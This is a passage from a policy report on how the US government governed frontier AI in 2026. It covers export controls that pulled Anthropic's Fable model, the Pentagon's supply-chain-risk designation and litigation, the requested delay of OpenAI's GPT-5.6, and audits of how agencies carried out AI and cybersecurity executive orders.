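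Rozenshtein finds the legal framework "facially plausible" but doubts that remote use is an export. The department's case is strongest for the weights, which are technology that someone could carry away. A control limited to weights would have applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including the researchers best placed to fix the problem, but not to ordinary users. Legal support is weakest for the part of the letter that took Fable away from the public.

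No judge ruled on the directive. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate it. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Anthropic never sued over the letter. Another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, concluded that negotiation may bring companies faster and better results than litigation. That is probably good advice for a company losing sales every day, but it leaves the department's legal theory untested, and the department can send the same letter again.

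### The Pentagon calls Anthropic a supply chain risk

Anthropic was already fighting the government over a different power when the letter arrived. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked it to let the military use its Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or perhaps treat its models as indispensable to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide them without the restrictions.

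Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company had to challenge the designations in two courts.

Anthropic won the first case on August 27, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had also denied it a fair process. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three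 challenged actions. The day after the designation became final, the official who had signed the memorandum emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin issued a permanent injunction but stressed that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

Anthropic lost the second case on September 25, when a divided federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which refers to the risk that any person may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is a way of manipulating it. It had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but the definition depended on what Anthropic does, not why. The majority agreed that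 Anthropic's public statements were protected speech. But it found that Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed, not because of what the company had said, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.

This is a very broad reading, since all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation remains in force. It keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, but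 does not bar other agencies from using Claude.

None of this concerned the public release of models, so it is weaker evidence about the voluntary framework than the export controls are. But it does show that a dispute with one department can be expensive for a developer. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3, the day after Trump signed the order inviting developers to cooperate.

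### The case for calling it licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that these events together amount to de facto licensing, which Sacks had warned Trump about in May. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system and that officials may have had legitimate reasons to act against Mythos. But he thinks the export controls were an implicit threat to every developer that came afterwards, and that OpenAI had certainly noticed by the time it agreed to its limited preview two weeks later.

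Dean Ball, who had served in the same administration, reached a similar conclusion from a different political position. When Trump signed the order, Ball predicted that the voluntary programme would turn out to be involuntary preapproval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's preview, he wrote that his prediction had come true. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

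Licensing is "de facto" precisely when the pressure comes from somewhere other than a licensing law. The administration's defenders would therefore do little to answer Conner and Ball by replying that Lutnick's letter did not rest on the order and so did not breach the no-licensing clause.

They can also point out that the controls lasted only 18 days. This argument has some merit, because officials did not keep Fable off the market once Anthropic had dealt with their stated concern, as they might have done if they simply wanted to hurt the company. But the controls were short partly because Anthropic conceded so much. It had filed confidentially to go public weeks before the letter arrived, so it had unusually strong reasons to avoid a long fight.

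The best reply is that OpenAI agreed to a request. The two White House offices cited no power to stop the release, and no published evidence shows that anyone threatened the company. OpenAI may also have wanted goodwill while officials were designing the framework. Still, Altman introduced the limited preview with the words "Bad news", and OpenAI's closest rival had just lost its two best products overnight, so even a polite request put pressure on the company.

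GPT-5.6 looks like de facto licensing. OpenAI had planned an open launch but delayed it for 13 days at the government's request, and let officials review its customers in the meantime. Fable fits less well, because Anthropic released it when it chose and the government intervened afterwards, which looks more like a product recall. Two interventions in one month are weak evidence of a licensing system, especially as the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. It is safer to say that officials in effect licensed GPT-5.6 and showed with Fable that they could undo a release.

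### Cooperation did not protect Anthropic

Anthropic let the government test its safeguards before releasing Fable, and nobody seems to dispute this. An anonymous source close to the company told the Miami Herald that officials had also approved the release, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's position that it grants no approvals. The department still restricted the model three days after launch.

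A review may not find every weakness, and officials would be foolish to ignore one that testers missed. But the episode changes the choice facing the two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch. Alder was supposed to gain goodwill by taking part in the review. If the Commerce Department can send a letter recalling its model a few days after the review ends, Alder has given up 30 days of secrecy and has no more protection from a recall than Birch, which refused to take part.

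Alder may still be better off. Anthropic's engineers were meeting Commerce officials by the following Monday, and a developer that already knows the testers could probably settle such a dispute sooner than one that doesn't. Cooperation seems to have helped Anthropic end the controls, though it did not prevent them.

### When officials govern by threat

Agencies often influence companies through warning letters, speeches and private meetings instead of binding rules, and did so long before frontier models existed. *Agency Threats* (2011), an essay in the Duke Law Journal by the law professor Tim Wu, is the best-known defence of this practice. Wu argues that it can be the wiser choice when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear, though many lawyers see it as a way of avoiding proper procedure. A threat lets an agency influence companies while it is still learning, whereas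 a formal rule made too early may fix a mistake in place for years, and doing nothing may let harmful practices become established.

Frontier AI in June 2026 fits Wu's conditions fairly well. The benchmark did not yet exist, and officials had to decide within weeks what to do about models that might help criminals break into banks. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for certainty may mean acting too late. The fit is poorer in another respect, because an industry can learn from a warning only if it can tell what the agency objects to, and Lutnick's letter gave no reasons.

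Such pressure works only if the agency has some power to fall back on, but it can work even if that power would not survive in court. Judge Lin took six months to strike down the first Pentagon designation, although she had suspended it within about a month. Legion's lawsuit was a week old when the controls ended. A company deciding whether to comply has to weigh the harm of giving way against the harm it would suffer in the months before a ruling, and those months are very damaging for a developer whose models go out of date within a year.

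The Constitution bars officials from using the threat of government sanctions to punish or suppress speech, though they may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), when it unanimously allowed the gun-rights group's case to go ahead. The group alleged that New York's chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurance companies to stop doing business with it. According to the complaint, she suggested to the insurer Lloyd's in a private meeting that she would overlook unrelated violations if it cut back its business with gun groups. To tell persuasion from coercion, the justices considered the official's authority, the wording and tone of the message, whether it mentioned bad consequences for refusal, and how the recipient understood it.

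Some of these considerations would help a developer in OpenAI's position, because the request came from a government that had just shut down a competitor's model. But *Vullo* protects speech, and officials asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 because of what the model could do to computers. As far as anyone knows, they had no objection to the company's opinions. No general constitutional rule forbids the government from pressuring a business. A developer could argue that releasing a model is itself speech, but that case would be much harder to win.

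Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes closer to *Vullo*, because the company had publicly criticised the government before the government acted. Yet one court found retaliation and another found no causal connection, on largely the same events. Lin had an unusually helpful record, including officials' public attacks on the company's views, and more discreet officials would leave less evidence.

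### Nobody to appeal to

A company that applies for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, receives a decision, and can usually challenge a refusal. Developers had none of this in the summer of 2026. CAISI could already test models' abilities but, as Hoefer says, no published standard linked the results to consequences. Developers also did not know the principle behind the controls. If the government wanted to stop only abilities that nobody could get elsewhere, Anthropic had a good defence, because it said other public models could do the same things. That defence was irrelevant if any sensitive ability was enough to justify controls, and nearly every frontier model was then at risk. The framework completed in August might have made clear which principle applied, but the administration kept it secret.

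Anthropic also had no hearing before the restriction took effect. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June 12 letter and were not required to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The government published nothing about the episode in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The public knows the letter's wording because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

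Courts could offer only limited help. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger usually cannot argue that the department acted arbitrarily or failed to give reasons. It has to show that the department went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion argued that the letter exceeded the statute, but access returned before a judge could consider the point.

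OpenAI would have had even less to challenge. The White House says that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". On that account, no official decided to delay GPT-5.6, so there was no decision for a judge to review or a congressional committee to examine. If a customer left off the list of partners complained, OpenAI would say it was acting at the government's request, and the government would say the choice was OpenAI's.

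Conner worries that a president could misuse such an arrangement. Officials might give one political party's national committee a new model before an election and withhold it from the other, or delay a company's release while a competitor in which the president's family had invested went ahead. His examples are hypothetical, and nothing suggests that either has happened, but a secret list of partners would make such favouritism hard to detect.

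If officials honestly believed that Fable, a public model, could be turned into a weapon, they had to act quickly, and Just Security points out that without broader safety rules the Commerce Department may have had no tool except private letters. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Members of Congress have since introduced bills to create and limit such a power. Until one passes, any developer that receives a letter will have to guess, as Anthropic did, what would satisfy the official who signed it.

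## How often agencies carry out what orders tell them to do

An executive order that places no duties on developers can work only through the officials it directs, so its effect depends largely on whether they follow it. Two groups have checked this closely for orders on AI. Researchers at Stanford University, mainly at its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its policy laboratory RegLab, search for public evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, can also request documents and interview officials.

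Studies found that agencies completed between 27 and 100 percent of the tasks examined. Agencies improved between 2022 and 2024, but part of the difference in results comes from which tasks the two research groups chose and what they accepted as proof of completion.

### Scoring an order

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) set out the method that Stanford has built on since. For each legal text, they listed every instruction to an official, usually introduced by "shall", and noted the responsible agency, the required result and any deadline. Then they searched for public evidence and marked each task as implemented (even if late), not implemented or not known.

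Even the number of tasks is a matter of judgement. Chilson found 136 deliverables in Biden's 2023 order, Stanford counted 150 requirements, and GAO reported "over 100". Every task also gets the same weight, so setting up a committee counts as much as launching a national research programme. Lawrence and colleagues conceded this and published their results line by line so that readers could decide which tasks mattered.

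Compliance is harder to check when an order uses vague verbs. Anyone can check whether an agency published a report by a deadline. But Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) points out that orders also tell officials to "consider" new guidance, "prioritize" funding or "streamline" a process. An official who considers an idea briefly and then drops it has complied. The instructions to "prioritize" in Trump's 2026 order are just as hard to check.

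Agencies sometimes have good reasons to keep their work secret. Biden's order required assessments of the risks that AI poses to critical infrastructure, and the Department of Homeland Security released few details of them, which is sensible if the details would help an attacker. But a researcher who relies on public evidence cannot tell whether an agency did the work in secret or failed to do it. The researcher could rely on the government's account instead, but then officials would be judging their own compliance.

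An agency can complete a task without changing anything. Biden told the Commerce Department only to propose rules for cloud companies, so that task counts as completed even though the rules never took effect.

### The AI orders of 2019 and 2020

Lawrence and colleagues first applied their method to two orders from Trump's first term and one statute. In Executive Order 13859 (2019), Trump told agencies to support AI research and plan how they would regulate AI. In Executive Order 13960 (2020), he set nine principles for the government's own use of AI and told agencies to publish lists of their uses. Congress passed the AI in Government Act the same month, calling for guidance on buying and using AI, a job category for AI specialists, and a centre of expertise to help agencies adopt the technology.

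The researchers searched in October and November 2022 and left out one task that was not yet due.

| | Tasks | Verified as done | Not done | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| 2020 order | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

In their abstract, the researchers write that they could verify "fewer than 40 percent" of the 45 tasks. This is true but makes the result sound better than it was. Twelve of 45 is 27 percent, and only the 2019 order, at 39 percent, came close to 40. (The main text of the paper gives the total as 11, but the percentages and the appendix fit 12.)

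The last column matters most because the researchers could not establish what had happened to more than half of the tasks. If agencies had in fact completed all 26, the success rate would be 84 percent. The count therefore shows that the public could not tell whether agencies were following most of their instructions, but it does not show that agencies ignored them.

Two of the requirements give better evidence because agencies had to meet them in public. The 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans describing their authority over AI and any rules they were considering. The White House budget office issued instructions for these plans about 16 months late and set a deadline of May 2021. By November 2022, five of the 41 agencies the researchers thought were covered had published a plan.

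The Department of Energy was among the five, and it had written "None" in every section of its plan. In a simple count, that plan is equal to the one from the Department of Health and Human Services, which identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI directly or indirectly and four regulatory actions it was planning.

The other public requirement was an inventory, or list, of AI uses. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies that might have been covered, 168 had no inventory and did not appear in a parent agency's. Many of them may not have used AI, and nobody had told agencies without any uses whether they had to say so. Lawrence and colleagues looked separately at 49 agencies and sub-agencies that an earlier study had found using or trying out AI. Of these, 23 (47 percent) had not published an inventory, which is the paper's firmest evidence of poor compliance.

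Some of the inventories that agencies did publish were plainly incomplete. Customs and Border Protection runs a facial recognition system for travellers and has a public website about it, but its department's inventory omitted the system. The Department of Energy listed 45 AI uses from three offices, although a fourth had earlier advertised more than 60 AI projects.

Unclear requirements seem to have been a bigger problem than defiance. The definition of AI was broad, with exceptions such as AI built into common commercial products, so officials had to decide for themselves what to list. Agencies also had trouble telling whether the requirements applied to them. The researchers asked a member of the responsible White House committee which agencies had to publish regulatory plans and got no answer. GAO later found that the White House science office had never told the agencies which of them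 had to do so. GAO recommended that the office send out a list, but the office disagreed.

Publicity seems to have helped. After Stanford released the findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation, and Congress held hearings. Some of those agencies might have posted them anyway.

### Checking the White House's claims about Biden's order

Biden's 2023 order was much easier to track. Each task generally had a lead agency, and 108 of the 150 had deadlines, almost all of them within a year. In the section on safety, which included the reporting duty on developers, 90 percent of tasks had deadlines. The White House also published regular fact sheets on progress, which it had not done for the earlier orders.

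Ninety days into Executive Order 14110, the White House announced that agencies had completed everything due by then, which came to 21 tasks on Stanford's list. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11 of them as complete and eight as in progress, and could not confirm the other two. The researchers described this as a 90 percent success rate, but that includes the tasks in progress, and the rate for completed tasks alone was 52 percent.

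The duty on developers was among the tasks in progress, and it was one of the hardest to check because the companies' answers were confidential. Stanford also found nothing outside the White House fact sheet to confirm that the Department of Transportation had set up a working group, and confidentiality does not explain that lack of evidence.

The gap between claims and evidence was smaller after 180 days. The White House again reported that agencies had completed every task due so far on time, 69 in total. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* confirmed 49 of them (71 percent), found 11 in progress, and lacked conclusive evidence for nine. Across the whole order, agencies had completed 54 of 150 tasks, though many of the others were not yet due.

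Stanford HAI last updated the status of the tasks on June 18, 2024, and stopped maintaining the tracker after Trump revoked the order. The tracker therefore covers less than eight of the almost fifteen months the order was in force. Its results show that agencies started quickly, but not how many tasks they eventually finished.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (September 2024) reached a more favourable result for the same order, finding that agencies had fully carried out all 13 tasks it examined. But GAO had deliberately chosen tasks with clear deliverables and deadlines no later than March 2024, mostly about organising officials and hiring specialists. Two only required someone to consider something. Another, a framework for approving AI tools for use on government cloud systems, was released on June 27, after its deadline. The result shows that agencies can complete well-defined administrative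 tasks, but it is weak evidence about the order's other 137 tasks.

Under Biden's order, the budget office told agencies to appoint chief AI officers and publish plans for complying with its rules on AI. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), by Stanford HAI and Stanford RegLab, examined both requirements and agencies' spending on AI. According to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, the White House and agencies had taken significant steps to organise and strengthen AI leadership, but consistent compliance across agencies still depended on senior officials pushing for it.

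### What GAO found inside the agencies

GAO's auditors can ask an agency what it has done, so they don't have to rely on public documents. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) reported that of 23 large civilian agencies, 10 had met all the AI requirements that applied to them, 12 had met only some, and one was exempt. Compliance was probably worse elsewhere in the government, since these agencies were among the largest and best-staffed.

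The inventories had increased in number more than they had improved in quality. Twenty of the agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but 15 of the 20 left out required information or got some of it wrong. Two listed systems they later decided were not AI.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, more than a year and a half later, agencies had carried out four of them, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One of the four concerned a schedule for future AI guidance, which Trump's 2020 order had told the budget office to publish. The office never published it, but GAO marked the recommendation as implemented in July 2024 because Biden's order contained a list of tasks and deadlines for the office, which served the same purpose. Trump revoked Biden's order six months later.

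In the 2025 report, GAO also listed 94 AI requirements then in force across the government, drawn from statutes, orders and guidance. It did not rate how well agencies met them. Officials at the budget office and the White House science office declined to meet the auditors, but the science office sent written comments.

The Small Business Administration is an extreme case of delay. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the agency published no inventory of AI uses for any year from 2021 to 2024. Its first appeared in March 2026, more than five years after the requirement was created and more than three years after it became part of a statute. The inventory listed seven uses, none close to full operation, but until it was published nobody outside the agency could have known how little the public was missing.

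### An order with a better record

In May 2021, after several serious attacks on government networks, Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity. It is a useful comparison for Trump's 2026 order because it covers similar ground and involves some of the same agencies. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) examined 55 tasks in Biden's order that involved leading or overseeing the rest of the government. By March 2024, one task no longer applied, and the responsible agencies had completed 49 of the other 54 (91 percent) and partly completed the remaining five.

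This order was easier to carry out because the budget office, NIST and CISA did most of the work, and all three already worked on the subject. It also built on a 2014 statute that requires every agency to have an information security programme. The agencies had also had almost three years to act, whereas Stanford checked Biden's AI order after three and six months. The raw percentages therefore don't show that officials took cybersecurity more seriously than AI.

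CISA had not issued its list of critical types of software, and a board that reviews major cyber incidents had not documented how it would improve its own work. The remaining three recommendations concerned money. The budget office could not show that it had worked out the cost of sharing information about threats, or that it had discussed with agencies what they would need to detect attacks on their computers and keep proper records of network activity.

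These 55 tasks were also the easier part of the job, because they mostly required central offices to write guidance, standards and contract language for other agencies to follow. GAO's 91 percent does not measure whether those agencies then secured their networks, so it does not prove that the government was safe. In January 2025, Biden signed another cybersecurity order (Federal Register, 2025), in which he called the earlier measures "foundational steps" and wrote that "more must be done" against attacks that were still disrupting critical services, though a president introducing a new order has a reason to stress unfinished business.

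### From Trump's 2025 order to the AI Action Plan

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 three days after revoking Biden's order. Its results followed the same pattern, coming quickly from the White House and more slowly from other agencies. Trump asked for an action plan on AI and new versions of the budget office's two Biden-era memos on using and buying AI. The budget office issued the new memos in April 2025, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July.

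This was excellent by the standards of the earlier AI orders. Trump's advisers finished all three documents within about six months, while the 2019 order's main memo was 16 months late. But each task belonged to an office that works directly for the president and ended with the publication of a document.

The memos set requirements for other agencies, such as publishing an AI strategy by the end of September 2025, but the action plan, as GAO describes it, only recommends policy actions. An agency can ignore a recommendation without disobeying an order, so Trump's advisers could fully carry out Executive Order 14179 with no guarantee that agencies would follow the plan.

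Under the purchasing guidance, agencies are supposed to share lessons from their AI purchases through a repository built by the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) reports that GAO reviewed four agencies: the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration itself. GAO found that none was ready to share lessons because none had a process for collecting them. All four accepted its recommendations.

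### What makes delivery more likely

White House attention seems to matter a good deal to whether agencies comply. Stanford HAI observed that agencies became better at complying and reporting over the years it tracked them, while the White House set up an AI council, convened the new chief AI officers and began to report publicly on progress. Lawrence and colleagues noticed a similar, smaller pattern after their study came out. All but one of the agencies that then posted inventories or explanations were in a group whose finances are under special authority of the budget office.

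The evidence cannot isolate this factor's effect, though. Biden's order also had clearer tasks, more deadlines and better-defined responsibilities than its predecessors, and Stanford was tracking its implementation. Any of these could have produced some of the improvement.

Agencies are probably more likely to carry out an order that names a responsible official, if only because they can't then say the task was someone else's. Trump's 2019 order required a category of agencies to publish regulatory plans, but the White House never said which agencies belonged to it, and most published nothing. Agencies carried out far more of the cybersecurity order, which put three bodies in charge.

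The evidence that deadlines make agencies more likely to carry out orders is limited. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* reports that, under earlier AI orders, agencies verifiably carried out tasks with deadlines at a considerably higher rate. Under the 2019 order, however, they carried out five of 11 tasks with deadlines and four of 12 without, and two more successes in the second group would have erased the difference. Agencies met none of the four deadlines in the AI in Government Act. Tasks with deadlines also tend to involve reports and memos, which researchers can find more easily than a change in priorities. Deadlines probably help, but mostly by giving outsiders a date to start asking questions.

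Agencies also need people and money, and an order cannot supply much of either. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2020 less than 2 percent of new American PhDs in machine learning went into government, while 60 percent went into industry. They also cite a study of 22,000 regulations reviewed by the White House, in which the political scientists Bolton, Potter and Thrower found that vacant leadership posts, too few staff and heavy workloads all made it harder for presidents to get their priority rules through. Research on front-line officials suggests that orders fail more often because agencies cannot carry them out than because officials oppose them.

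Lawrence and colleagues think this is the best explanation for their own results but don't rule out others. An agency that has many tasks and answers to several overseers may neglect tasks that nobody enforces or that seem remote from its main job. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, whose scientists use AI constantly, reported 36 of the 49 uses in the Commerce Department's inventory. It may have wanted to show Congress why it deserved more money, which it later received.

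Officials may also hold back if they expect an order to be revoked. Trump signed the 2020 order after he had lost the election, and researchers could verify the completion of only two of its 16 tasks. That result is consistent with officials holding back, although Biden kept the order in place. The short deadlines in Biden's own order may reflect the same concern. Stanford's researchers suggested that the White House wanted to finish as much as possible before an election that might bring in a president who would revoke it.

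The record on AI does not show that agencies obey statutes more faithfully than orders, at least in the short run. Agencies had verifiably completed one of the six tasks in the AI in Government Act, a lower rate than for the 2019 order. The Small Business Administration ignored the inventory requirement after Congress enacted it, just as it had before.

A statute makes a requirement harder to abolish. Congress wrote the inventories into law in December 2022, so a president can no longer end the requirement by revoking an order. The inventories have lasted through two changes of administration since the order that created them. A Brookings study summarised by the Digital Government Hub (2026) found that the number of reported uses grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025, to more than 3,600 at 41 agencies. The growth reflects both wider use of AI and better reporting. A statute can also provide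 for outside checks. GAO audited the 2021 cybersecurity order partly because the 2014 law requires it to report periodically on agencies' security.

Trump's 2026 order names the officials responsible for the early-access framework and gives them a deadline, which should help ensure the work gets done. But Stanford's method would be hard to apply to this order because so much of the work can stay secret. Officials could complete every task in section 3 without leaving any public evidence that they had done it well.

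## What has followed the 2026 order so far

Six months after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, civilian agencies have a new directive on patching software, and a clearinghouse for software flaws is running. Officials say they finished the framework for reviewing frontier models on time, but they had not published it as of mid-October. The order sets nine tasks, eight of them due in the summer of 2026.

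| Task | Due | Public evidence | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) Defence of national security systems | July 2 | The order tells a committee to "prioritize" this and requires no public result | Which systems became safer, and by how much |
| 2(b) Defence of the Pentagon's own systems | July 2 | Also an instruction to "prioritize", with no public result required | What the department did differently |
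| 2(c) Directives and defensive tools for civilian agencies and others | July 2 | CISA issued a binding directive on patching on June 10 | Whether agencies can meet its deadlines, and whether hospitals, banks and utilities got frontier models |
| 2(d) Clearinghouse for software flaws | July 2 | The White House announced it on July 14, and its reporting tool followed in mid-August | Which companies take part, and how many flaws it has helped to fix |
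| 2(e) Search for grant money | July 2 | The budget office had to reach a finding but did not have to publish it | Whether any money existed, and who received it |
| 2(f) Wider hiring route for cybersecurity specialists | August 1 | The personnel office urged agencies on July 30 to use the programme | How many specialists agencies hired because of the order |
| 3(a) Classified benchmark and threshold | August 1 | Officials' statements | What the tests measure, where the threshold lies and which models pass it |
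| 3(b) Voluntary framework | August 1 | An official said it was finished on time, and companies commented on a draft | Almost all of its contents |
| 4 Prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers | None | Another instruction to "prioritize", with no target | Whether prosecutors brought cases they would otherwise have dropped |

For four of the nine tasks, officials could comply fully without publishing anything. On June 5, Trump added to the military side of the work with a national security memorandum. According to the Congressional Research Service, it tells defence, energy and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centres and advanced AI technology. The memorandum isn't evidence that officials finished the tasks already in the order.

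### Three days to fix the worst flaws

CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 eight days after the signing, about three weeks before it was due. The directive changes how civilian agencies decide which software flaws to fix first. For each flaw, an agency must consider whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and how much control it would give them. If all four answers indicate the highest risk, the agency must fix the flaw within three days and check whether someone has already broken in. Federal deadlines had averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026).

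CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA said the directive reflects priorities in Trump's order. But the work was probably under way before June 2, because eight days is very little time to write rules for more than a hundred agencies, and CISA had already discussed the shorter deadlines with a few of them. If so, the idea came from CISA, and the order added a deadline and some political weight.

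CISA expects the directive to save effort overall. At one large agency it studied, only 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group, and about 60 percent could wait for the next system update. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, liked the clearer rules but doubted that so many agencies could work that fast. A Verizon report cited by CISA officials gives his doubts some support. It found that organisations in general fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and took a median of 43 days.

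Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to adopt the new deadlines, so it is too early to know how they will work in practice. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that CISA's guidance does not address flaws that have no patch.

Besides patching, section 2(c) requires CISA to expand its AI-enabled defensive tools and help others, including rural hospitals, get them. In the week of the signing, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, promised federal agencies access to AI platforms within days, according to Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026). But *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reported that on June 11 officials were still considering whether CISA should use Anthropic's Mythos to scan agencies' networks,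 so CISA was itself waiting for such a model. The export-control letter that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 for everyone came a day later.

### Gold Eagle

The White House announced the Treasury's clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, twelve days late. A senior official told reporters that engineers from government and industry would sort the reported flaws by urgency and fix them. Hadas Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House declined to say which companies were taking part.

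The administration also did not specify which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Data protection matters because a list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers.

CISA and the Treasury launched Gold Eagle's software in mid-August. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes a tool that takes in reports of flaws, checks them and removes duplicates. A report that passes opens a case in CISA's existing system for coordinating the disclosure of flaws. The tool is more modest than the July announcement suggested, and probably more useful. AI has greatly increased the number of reports, and a filter in front of an existing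 system is less likely to confuse people than a rival system, which Sara Ann Brackett worried about when Trump signed the order.

In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Under Stanford's scoring method, the Treasury completed its task, but late. An outsider would need to know how many flaws Gold Eagle confirmed and how quickly anyone fixed them to tell whether hospitals and banks are safer. Gold Eagle coordinates the work but cannot order a company to repair its software.

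### Five hundred engineers

The hiring task concerned the Tech Force, a programme that has brought early-career technologists into government for two-year terms since December 2025. Trump told the Office of Personnel Management to expand its route for cybersecurity specialists. The office had already started taking applications for that route in April, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Opens Applications for New Cybersecurity Role*.

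On July 30, two days before the deadline, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies to include cybersecurity in their hiring plans for the next fiscal year and encouraged them to recruit through the Tech Force (MeriTalk, *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*). Encouraging agencies to use the Tech Force might count as expanding it, but a strict reading would require new places or a faster process.

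About ten Tech Force recruits were at work in May, about 60 in June and about 500 by mid-November, against a goal of 1,000 for the first group. The total also includes software engineers and other roles, so it does not show how many people agencies hired to defend their networks. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) also reports complaints about slow onboarding, which is hard to fix with an order that adds no money or staff.

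### The unpublished framework

On Monday, August 3, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final and that companies would come in the next day to discuss it. The official gave CBS News no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the White House also withheld the framework itself, which is not classified.

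An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish the document just because it was unclassified, the Croatian site tportal reports in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. Developers and researchers would learn the criteria and testing methods if they needed them. The administration was also talking to many more companies than the three that had seen the draft.

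Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, since people could use them to cheat. The rest of the framework is supposed to cover confidentiality, the handling of intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners, and publishing it seems unlikely to help anyone cheat. Officials may have wanted to keep negotiating before they committed themselves in public, but by October they had had a finished document for more than two months.

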